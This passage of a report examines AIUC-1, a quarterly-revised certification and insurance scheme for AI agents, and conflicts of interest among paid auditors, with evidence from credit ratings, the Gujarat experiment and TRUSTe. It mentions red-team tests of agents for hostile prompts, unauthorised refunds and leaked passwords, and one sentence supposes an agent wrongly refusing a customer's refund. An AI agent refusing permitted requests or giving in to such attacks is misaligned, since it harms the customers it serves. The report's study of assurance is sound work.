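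Companies with long reporting periods had much less than the 16 months' notice that rule appears to give. For a report covering the 12 months to December 15, 2018, the period began in December 2017, four months after AICPA issued the criteria. Any new control had to be running by then to produce a full year of evidence.

Under the current SOC 2 draft, AICPA would instead apply the new criteria to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, and let companies adopt them early, according to Umesh. Basing the cutoff on an engagement's start date should give companies more time to prepare. Buyers could also see reports under both the old and new criteria well into 2028, and would have to check which criteria each report used.

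Companies certified under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had three years to move to the 2022 edition before their old certificates lapsed at the end of October 2025. Three years is reasonable for a standard about how a company manages security, but an agent may go through ten underlying models in that time.

Because AIUC tests certified agents every quarter, it could phase in each release. It could add new attack scenarios to the next quarterly test, since vendors don't have to write anything to take part, and leave new policies and records until the next annual audit. AIUC would then test a coding agent for leaked passwords within three months of the July release, even if the vendor's auditor didn't review the related documents until the following spring.

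### Crosswalks and tests after a release

A reworded requirement is harder to spot in an older crosswalk than a new one, because a new one has no row there. Suppose a company matched E005 in January to another framework's rule on choosing suppliers, and AIUC then rewrote E005 to cover data storage. The row still has a valid number on both sides, so the table doesn't show that the match is now wrong. The company may go on using its supplier policy as evidence about data storage.

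The simplest protection is to name both editions in the crosswalk. The Secure Controls Framework does this in the heading of its SOC 2 mapping, which lists the 2017 criteria (with the revised guidance of 2022) and version 2026.1 of the framework's own catalogue. When AICPA adopts new criteria, readers will be able to see that the mapping covers the old ones.

A change in wording can also leave a test covering only part of a requirement. In LatticeFlow's January copy, A006 concerned personal data leaking through an agent's outputs. The July text covers outputs and logs. A test that checks only the agent's replies could have covered all of A006 as LatticeFlow worded it in January, but it now misses personal data in the logs, even if somebody has copied the link between test and requirement into the new release.

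Changing the tests also makes it harder to track an agent's performance over time. Suppose the refund agent passes 98 percent of trials in April and 94 percent in July, but the testers replaced many scenarios in between. The agent may have become worse, or the new tests may be harder. If the testers also run the April scenarios on the July version and it passes 97 percent of them, the agent accounts for about one point of the drop and the new scenarios for about three. Running the old scenarios again takes one extra round of trials, and it lets the buyer keep comparing results over time.

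### Slower cycles at other organisations

| Framework | Recent editions | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | January, April and July 2026 | Three months |
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.0 in July 2025, guidelines for version 1.1 in June 2026 | About a year so far |
| SOC 2 criteria | 2016, 2017, draft for 2027 | One to ten years, with revised guidance in 2022 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Revision 4 in 2013, Revision 5 in 2020 | About seven years, with smaller updates between |
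| ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition in 2023 | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |

The AI Controls Matrix is closest to AIUC-1 in speed. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance asks companies that build AI applications to review their AI audit policies at least once a year to account for new technology and regulations. A company that reviewed them only once a year would often be working from an AIUC-1 release several quarters old.

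The SOC 2 criteria, on which an accountant has to reach a judgement, have stayed the same since 2017, but AICPA revised the points of focus beneath them in October 2022. Points of focus describe matters the accountant may consider, but it is not compulsory to address each one. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists the topics of the revision, including network diagrams, hardware inventories and cutting off remote employees' access as soon as they leave, and describes them as new control requirements. That is too strong for points of focus, though many companies will treat them as requirements if their accountant asks about each one.

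AICPA's draft for 2027 would go further, combining overlapping criteria, removing unneeded ones, adding new ones and reorganising the whole set, according to Umesh. KPMG expects the new criteria to be designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, a shorter report that companies can publish. The 2017 criteria also serve AICPA's separate report on a company's cybersecurity. The narrower purpose should make the new criteria easier to apply, but the reorganisation means every existing SOC 2 crosswalk will need revising.

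The draft's new points of focus include AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the risks of automated decisions. These are much closer to AIUC-1's subject than anything in the 2017 criteria. But because they are points of focus, a SOC 2 opinion under the new criteria won't necessarily mean that the accountant examined how an agent handles a hostile prompt.

In November, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria for describing the system that a SOC 2 report covers. For a company that sells agents, the description criteria may matter as much as the control criteria, because buyers use the description to find out whether the report covers the agent at all.

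The joint offering combines these two schedules. AIUC is due to publish four releases between the end of October 2026 and the date the new SOC 2 criteria would take effect. The accountant's part of a joint report could therefore look the same from one year to the next while the agent's part changes substantially.

### Speed against comparability

Quarterly releases make the most sense where the technology changes quickly. AIUC added requirements for coding agents in July 2026, when companies were already using them to rewrite large programs. Under a seven-year cycle, auditors would have had no agreed requirement on passwords in generated code until most of today's agents were out of use. Waiting is already a problem with NIST's planned volume on agents, which NIST doesn't aim to finish until 2027.

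Frequent changes also make certificates harder for buyers to compare. If one vendor earned its certificate in June and another in August, both have the same badge, but their auditors worked from different texts. The difference may be trivial for two support agents but important for two coding agents. Zeltser, who has written about certifications since SAS 70, a forerunner of SOC 2, observes that the worth of each new certification settles over several cycles as auditors compete. With AIUC-1, auditors and buyers have to learn that worth while the text keeps changing.

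Revisions also create work for vendors, who may have to write new policies, change settings and recheck old evidence with each release. A large company can assign someone to this, but at a start-up the same engineer may have to choose between updating documents and fixing the agent.

A good compromise is to revise each layer of the standard as fast as it goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues judged that assurance about governance lasts longest and assurance about models expires fastest. By that reasoning, AIUC could change test scenarios at any time, controls every quarter and requirements once a year, with an exception for urgent threats. The falling number of changed requirements in 2026 suggests AIUC may already be moving this way.

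This arrangement would need clearer labels, because dates don't show how much a release changed. Software developers often use a three-part version number, in which the first part changes when an update breaks something that used to work, the second when it adds a feature, and the third when it fixes an error. Under a similar scheme, correcting the NIST reference would change the third part, adding B010 would change the second, and rewriting E005 would change the first. A vendor could then tell from the version number whether its old evidence still fits.

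### OSCAL, a machine-readable format

Much of the work after a release is comparing documents, which software can do if they have a fixed structure. NIST developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) for this purpose with FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use. OSCAL defines how to write controls and assessments as structured data in formats such as JSON and XML. NIST publishes SP 800-53 in OSCAL.

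OSCAL uses a series of linked documents. The table shows what each could contain if AIUC-1 used the format, with the refund agent as the example:

| OSCAL document | Possible contents for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | The requirements and controls in one release of AIUC-1 |
| Profile | The requirements that apply to this agent, without B010 because it writes no code |
| System security plan | How the vendor meets each one, such as a $50 cap under D003 |
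| Assessment plan | The tests to run, such as 300 attempts at an unauthorised refund |
| Assessment results | Four improper refunds in the first run, none in the retest |
| Plan of action and milestones | Any repairs still open, with an owner and a deadline |

Each document refers to the one it builds on, so a reader can trace a test result back through the plan to a requirement in a particular release. When AIUC publishes a new catalogue, a program could compare it with the old one, list the changed requirements, and follow the links to the affected evidence and tests. On the day of the release, the vendor would get a list of items to review. For E005, the program would flag the old cloud criteria for someone to check.

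The format could also prevent some of the smaller problems. NIST's catalogue marks each withdrawn control and links it to the control that absorbed it, so software could send a reader from E007 to E004 automatically. OSCAL documents can list the outside works they cite, so a program could check the list for older editions such as NIST's 2023 taxonomy. NIST also has an OSCAL format for crosswalks, which records the two documents a mapping connects.

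The comparison works only if the official text is available in a structured form. LatticeFlow rewrote each requirement in its catalogue to begin with "Ensure that". A program comparing that copy with AIUC's July text would report that all 49 shared requirements had changed, so a vendor could not tell which ones really had.

Even with official files, a person has to judge whether a change matters. Software can detect that C005 has a new title, but not that the duty is much the same. It also can't check whether the evidence is true. If a vendor records a $50 cap in its security plan but the live system allows $500, the OSCAL file will be valid even though the cap it records is wrong.

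AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that machine-readable formats may make assurance records easier to reuse and compare, but should remain optional. Keeping them optional is sensible for banks and their suppliers, some of which are too small to rebuild their records around a new format. The owner of a standard would have much less work to do. AIUC would have to convert 51 requirements once and update the file each quarter, and every auditor, vendor and crosswalk author could then use the same copy.

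## What theory, experiments and past schemes show about certificates

Vendors pay for AIUC-1 certificates, so AIUC and its auditors earn more when more agents pass. AIUC-1 is too new to have much of a record, but companies in other fields have long paid the certifiers who judge them, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### Five jobs at one company

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He considers this more serious than the vendor's control over scope. He also cites security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

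AIUC faces a different temptation at each step. When it writes the standard, it can make burdensome controls optional. When it accredits auditors, it can drop an auditor that vendors find too demanding. When it tests an agent, it chooses how hard to attack it, and when it decides whether to issue a certificate, it may lose a year's fee by refusing. Each new certificate also brings it a possible insurance customer. No public evidence shows that AIUC has given in to any of these temptations.

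Who pays for certification could affect when testing stops. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder and chief executive, said that when to stop is a judgement call that depends on how much assurance people want and will pay for. He was speaking in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview whose host had invested in AIUC. Security testers in general would probably agree with him. But the vendor pays AIUC, under a yearly contract that Kvist put in the five or six figures, and the buyers who would benefit from another week of test attacks don't pay for it directly.

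Auditors face a simpler conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses its auditor and can choose another next year. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have hurt the credibility of SOC 2. Schellman also depends on its clients for repeat work, although it says its policy of not advising them leaves it free of conflicts of interest.

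### The insurance reply

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them "skin in the game", because AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. Kvist contrasts AIUC with Moody's, the credit-rating agency, which he says had only trust at stake when the bonds it rated failed in 2008. He also points to fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, who set building rules and inspected houses because they paid when houses burned down. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products.

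The strength of the reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses, which is small. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies for insurers. The insurers pay the claims, and AIUC's income depends on their profit from the policies. Mindgard, citing media reports, names Beazley as one of these insurers. Mindgard also says AIUC keeps a commission on premiums and may earn more if claims are low.

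In a hypothetical example, a vendor pays AIUC $60,000 a year for certification, plus a $100,000 premium for $5 million of cover, of which AIUC keeps $20,000 as commission. If the agent causes a $5 million loss, the insurer pays $5 million, while AIUC loses at most its commission and keeps the $60,000 fee.

AIUC's larger risk is that insurers would stop working with it after heavy losses, which Kvist said would put it out of business. That is a real deterrent, but it relies on AIUC's concern for its reputation, much as it did with Moody's. Reputation may be a better safeguard for AIUC than it was for Moody's, because a few insurers with their own money at risk probably watch more closely than thousands of bond buyers did.

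AIUC has no insurance stake in a certified agent whose vendor buys no policy. Kvist said the companies seeking certification and those seeking insurance overlap a lot. Dattani thinks almost every valuable use of AI needs independent testing, but could imagine some lower-risk uses going without insurance. The historical examples also differ from AIUC-1 in who paid. Philadelphia's insurers inspected houses to protect their own money, whereas vendors pay AIUC to test their agents.

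### What the policies cover

ElevenLabs announced that its voice agents have the first active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, after 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. It says companies can now insure against an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The announcement doesn't include the insurer's name, the coverage limit or the exclusions, so outsiders can't tell which failures the insurer would pay for.

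AIUC said at its launch that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). Neely reported in *AIUC $40m* (September 2026) that the company had raised another $40 million on the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. A $50 million policy would leave three-quarters of such a loss uninsured.

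Neely argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because a price with exclusions disciplines companies faster than a framework document does. But Dattani describes AIUC's test results as synthetic data for pricing, which insurers use to estimate what a failure seen in testing would cost in use. This weakens Neely's argument, because the insurer isn't judging the risk separately. If the tests miss a weakness, the certificate and the premium will both be wrong.

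Insurance also gives nobody a reason to prevent harms that don't lead to claims. If an agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the shopper is unlikely to sue, so the insurer loses nothing. A company that followed only the insurer's interests would work much harder on data leaks and large payments than on small injustices, however many there were.

A policy that clearly covers agents is still valuable to a buyer. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that the market is split on AI coverage. Policies that don't mention AI, including cyber policies and errors and omissions policies (which cover professional mistakes), could lead to disputes over claims. A retailer might therefore want its vendor to have an AIUC-backed policy even if it put little weight on the certificate.

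### Rare losses and missing claims

Kvist said nobody yet knows how large the worst AI losses will be or how often they will happen. He thinks a few very large failures could account for most of the losses, as in nuclear power. US law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but caps their liability.

When major losses are rare, their absence is weak evidence that a certifier is careful. Suppose AIUC certifies 100 insured agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major loss each year. The chance of three years without one is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. If lenient testing doubled the risk, the chance would be 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. AIUC and the insurer therefore wouldn't learn much about the quality of the testing from three profitable years without a major loss.

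Smaller losses happen more often and would be more informative. Dattani said large companies were losing about a million dollars at a time to AI failures, and smaller companies thousands or tens of thousands. He said insurers may never see many of these losses because companies write them off. No claims record for AIUC-1-certified agents appears to be public, so outsiders can't check whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

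AIUC has described parametric insurance policies, which could help. Under such a policy, the insurer pays a sum agreed in advance when a defined event happens, without a long court case to settle the amount. For the refund agent, the event could be any payment larger than the order. More failures would lead to recorded claims, and the claims would come sooner. AIUC could then publish the number of payouts alongside the number of agents covered.

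### How paid certifiers drift towards leniency

A certifier can become lenient without anyone taking a bribe. Consider an audit firm that earns $50,000 a year from a vendor and expects to keep it as a client for five years, for a total of $250,000. The firm finds a control that is neither clearly adequate nor clearly inadequate. If it fails the control, it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the vendor will leave, which is an expected loss of:

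0.4 × $250,000 = $100,000

If the firm passes the control, there may be a 2 percent chance that the agent later fails in public and somebody traces the failure to the audit. Leniency is then profitable unless that event would cost the firm more than:

$100,000 / 0.02 = $5 million

The firm's managers may never do this calculation. But auditors who give clients the benefit of the doubt keep more of them than strict auditors do, so over time the lenient ones do a larger share of the audits.

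Letting vendors choose among auditors can inflate results even if every auditor is honest. An unsafe agent with a 20 percent chance of passing any one audit has a 49 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent audits (1 − 0.8³). If the vendor can try all three auditors and publish only the best result, the certificate is much less informative than any single audit.

Credit ratings are the best-studied example. Investors once paid for ratings, but since the 1970s bond issuers have paid the agencies that rate them. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to the same bonds. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those dates, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once it also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

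Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that competition from a third agency, Fitch, made credit ratings less reliable. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

Rating agencies faced several of these pressures with mortgage bonds before 2008. A few banks brought them a lot of repeat business, the bonds were complex enough to leave room for judgement, and losses took years to appear. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, so leniency doesn't explain all of the downgrades.

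AI agents are also complex, and their worst failures may be rare and appear late. AIUC has one advantage over the rating agencies, because a vendor it refuses can't get the same certificate elsewhere. Mindgard expects other organisations to launch rival certificates, which would shrink that advantage. Vendors can choose among several accredited auditors, so the documentary part of the audit is already under competitive pressure.

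### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from a field experiment in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system.

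They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For plants in the treatment group, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, soon after the original visit.
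- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. In the treatment group, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

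Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill can't explain the false readings under the old one.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have had little effect if the plants had still paid the auditors. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual price of an audit, which may have let auditors do more thorough work.

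The finding that the payer influences doubtful results probably carries over to agents, but the 80 percent figure doesn't. Many of Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where buyers didn't care about accuracy, while AIUC-1's auditors include large firms with reputations to protect. Gujarat's regulator could also penalise or close a plant, whereas a vendor that fails an AIUC-1 audit loses a sales advantage. The vendor therefore has less reason than a Gujarat plant to press for a false pass, but also less reason to fix the agent if it can be sold without a certificate.

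Checking auditors' work could be easier for agents than for factories. Smoke from a factory chimney varies from day to day, which gives an auditor an excuse when a second reading differs. A vendor can save an exact copy of its agent, so a second tester can run the same requests on the same version. Results will still vary, but repeated runs will show whether the two testers' results differ by more than chance would explain.

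### The TRUSTe seal

A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites. Edelman judged sites' trustworthiness using SiteAdvisor, a service that tested them for problems such as harmful downloads and spam.

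Edelman found that 5.4 percent of the sites certified by TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the uncertified ones. This gap implies that untrustworthy sites held the seal about 2.2 times as often as trustworthy ones. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He attributes it to adverse selection: untrustworthy sites gain more from a seal, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out.

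The study doesn't show that TRUSTe made any site worse, and about 95 percent of certified sites had no problem that SiteAdvisor detected. The seal and the tests also covered different things, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still send visitors a harmful program. A visitor who took the seal as a sign of general safety would still have been misled.

Edelman found no such problem with the Better Business Bureau's competing privacy seal, which had stricter requirements. This suggests that a certifier can overcome adverse selection by rejecting enough bad applicants. If vendors of unsafe agents are twice as likely to apply as vendors of safe ones, and all the safe agents pass, the certifier has to reject more than half of the unsafe agents for the certified group to be safer than the market as a whole.

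AIUC-1 should do better than TRUSTe did because AIUC tests the agents. Kvist said the first round of tests finds failure rates of up to 25 percent for certain attacks, and that these rates often fall by 90 percent after repairs. If those figures are typical, weak vendors have to improve or drop out. But AIUC measured both figures itself and also helps with the repairs, so a separate laboratory would need to repeat the final round to confirm the 90 percent drop.

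Certifiers may also fail to carry out the repeat checks they promise. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, although it told the public that it checked every certified site each year. TRUSTe settled. AIUC-1 calls for quarterly tests. Buyers of certified agents are better placed than visitors to a website with a TRUSTe seal because they can ask the vendor for evidence of the latest test, but this doesn't protect buyers who rely on the badge alone.

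### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has more encouraging results. It certifies that an organisation has five basic protections against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access controls and malware protection. In 2024 the UK government reported that organisations with these controls made 92 percent fewer insurance claims than those without.

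Such a large difference is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the certificate's effect, because organisations choose whether to apply and those that do may already have been more careful. The headline figure doesn't adjust for differences in size, industry or earlier security.

An example shows how much selection could explain. Assume that careful organisations make 1 claim a year per 100 organisations and careless ones make 15. If every certified organisation is careful, and 80 percent of the others are careless, the claim rates are:

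certified: 1 per 100
uncertified: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 15 = 12.2 per 100

The certified group makes 92 percent fewer claims even though certification changed nothing. This result requires extreme assumptions, so the controls probably do prevent some attacks, though it is unclear how many.

The evidence is also weaker for agents because Cyber Essentials covers well-known weaknesses that many attackers exploit in the same way. Installing an update closes a particular hole for good, but a filter against hostile prompts may fail as soon as someone finds a new wording.

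AIUC would have trouble making even this kind of comparison, because it offers its insurance to companies that earn the certificate. Without similar policies for uncertified agents, it has no second claim rate to compare. An insurer that covers both groups could publish the comparison. AIUC could still find out whether its tests predict losses by checking whether certified agents with worse test results later have more claims.

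### Britain's plan for an assurance market

The UK government has tried to improve the quality of the AI auditing profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department expected this to pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI came down. Independent third-party firms were a small part of this market.

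ICAEW (2025), the accountants' professional body, reported that the government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government judged the market too young for general requirements that firms could be certified against. It decided to start with the profession.

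*One year on* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, lists the roadmap's four immediate actions: the government would form a consortium, develop a skills framework, set out good practice on auditors' access to information, and launch an innovation fund. Burges Salmon, another law firm, describes plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a certification scheme for individual professionals. It also explains that companies may withhold information from auditors because it is confidential or sensitive, or because they don't know what an auditor needs.

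The consortium had started work by September 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, announced the consortium's launch, with Emma McGuigan as chair. BCS leads the work on the profession, according to techUK, while the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute support the work on innovation and measurement. The fund is worth £11 million, according to the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026).

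A skills framework would help a buyer avoid an incompetent auditor, and better access to information would help a competent auditor, but neither changes who pays for the audit. The Gujarat auditors had the skills to measure pollution, yet some of them reported honestly under one system and falsely under another. A code of ethics might restrain some auditors, but a voluntary code does little to help an honest firm that loses clients to a lenient one. To address that problem, the consortium will have to consider how vendors choose and pay for their audits.

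### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside accreditation | AIUC alone decides who may audit | Vendors still choose and pay the auditor |
| Random assignment and central payment | Auditors compete to please vendors | Whoever controls the pool can favour some auditors |
| Repeat checks by a second tester | False or careless results go unnoticed | Checks have little effect without penalties |
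| Published failures | Buyers can't compare auditors or see refusals | Vendors may avoid a scheme that reveals bad results |
| Separate tester and issuer | AIUC judges agents using its own tests | A tester may depend on the issuer for work |

Outside accreditation would address Zeltser's point that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. An accreditation body could also investigate complaints about AIUC, but accreditation wouldn't remove the pressure to be lenient. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had officially recognised the main credit-rating agencies since 1975, but they still inflated the ratings of mortgage bonds.

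Random assignment of auditors has the best evidence, at least when combined with central payment and checks. AIUC could introduce it without a new law, because it controls the list of auditors and the certificate. Vendors would pay a standard fee into a fund, and a draw would decide which qualified auditor got the job. A new auditor would need time to learn how the agent works, so a vendor might keep the same one for two or three years before the next draw. Someone other than AIUC should run the draw, since AIUC could otherwise steer work to auditors it prefers.

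Repeat checks don't need to cover every audit. If a second tester rechecks a random 20 percent of audits, an auditor that wrongly passes five agents in a year has a 67 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The second tester should use the same saved version of the agent and add some scenarios of its own, because if the original tests were too easy, a bad agent could pass them again.

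Another experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), shows why penalties matter. Gujarat's regulator more than doubled its inspections of a random group of plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties, and average pollution didn't fall significantly. AIUC would therefore need to state in advance the penalty for an auditor whose results turn out to be wrong, such as losing its accreditation after a second serious error.

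The easiest remedy is to publish failures. AIUC could report how many applicants each auditor assessed, how many received certificates, and how many certificates it suspended. The figures should also include first-round failures. Vendors usually fix problems before the final decision, so a 100 percent pass rate might have an innocent explanation. AIUC has already endorsed part of this idea. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, it disclosed its commercial interest in third-party assurance and said assessors' independence and conflicts of interest should be transparent.

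The last remedy is to separate the tester from the issuer. Outside laboratories could run the tests while AIUC issued the certificates, or AIUC could run the tests and let an independent panel decide whether to certify. Insurers could also pay for the testing, which would bring AIUC-1 closer to the historical examples its founders admire. An insurer with $5 million at stake has good reason to want a hard test, although it would still care most about the losses its policy covers.

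AIUC could begin by publishing failures and repeating checks, because neither requires a new organisation. Doing so would also show whether the more disruptive changes are necessary. If second testers nearly always agreed with the original results, Zeltser and Korman's objection would be much weaker.

### Correlated false confidence

Even if every tester were independent of vendors, buyers wouldn't be protected from a mistake that all the testers share. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board about "correlated false confidence" from relying on a few assurance providers or a few testing methods. The warning therefore applies to AIUC itself, which tests every AIUC-1 agent.

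An insurer might cover 100 certified agents, each with a 1 percent chance of a hidden weakness that would cause a $5 million loss. If the weaknesses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about one loss, and ten or more would be extremely unlikely. If all the agents passed the same flawed test and share one weakness, there is a 99 percent chance of no loss and a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million in both cases, but only the second could ruin a small insurer. In the second case, the insurer would also see no losses in most years before the failure.

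Shared technology adds to the risk. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform can start as much as 75 percent of the way towards certification, because the platform already includes many of the safeguards. This saves its customers work, and a well-built shared safeguard may be better than ones each customer improvises. But a flaw in a shared safeguard could affect every certified agent on the platform at once.

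Some remedies for conflicts of interest could make this problem worse. A single public laboratory would be independent of vendors, but it would miss the same weaknesses in every agent it tested. Several laboratories with their own scenarios would be safer if vendors couldn't choose the easiest one. AIUC could reserve part of each quarterly test for a randomly chosen outside laboratory and keep that laboratory's scenarios secret from AIUC's staff. If the laboratory found a weakness that AIUC's own tests had missed, AIUC would have reason to retest the other certified agents for it.
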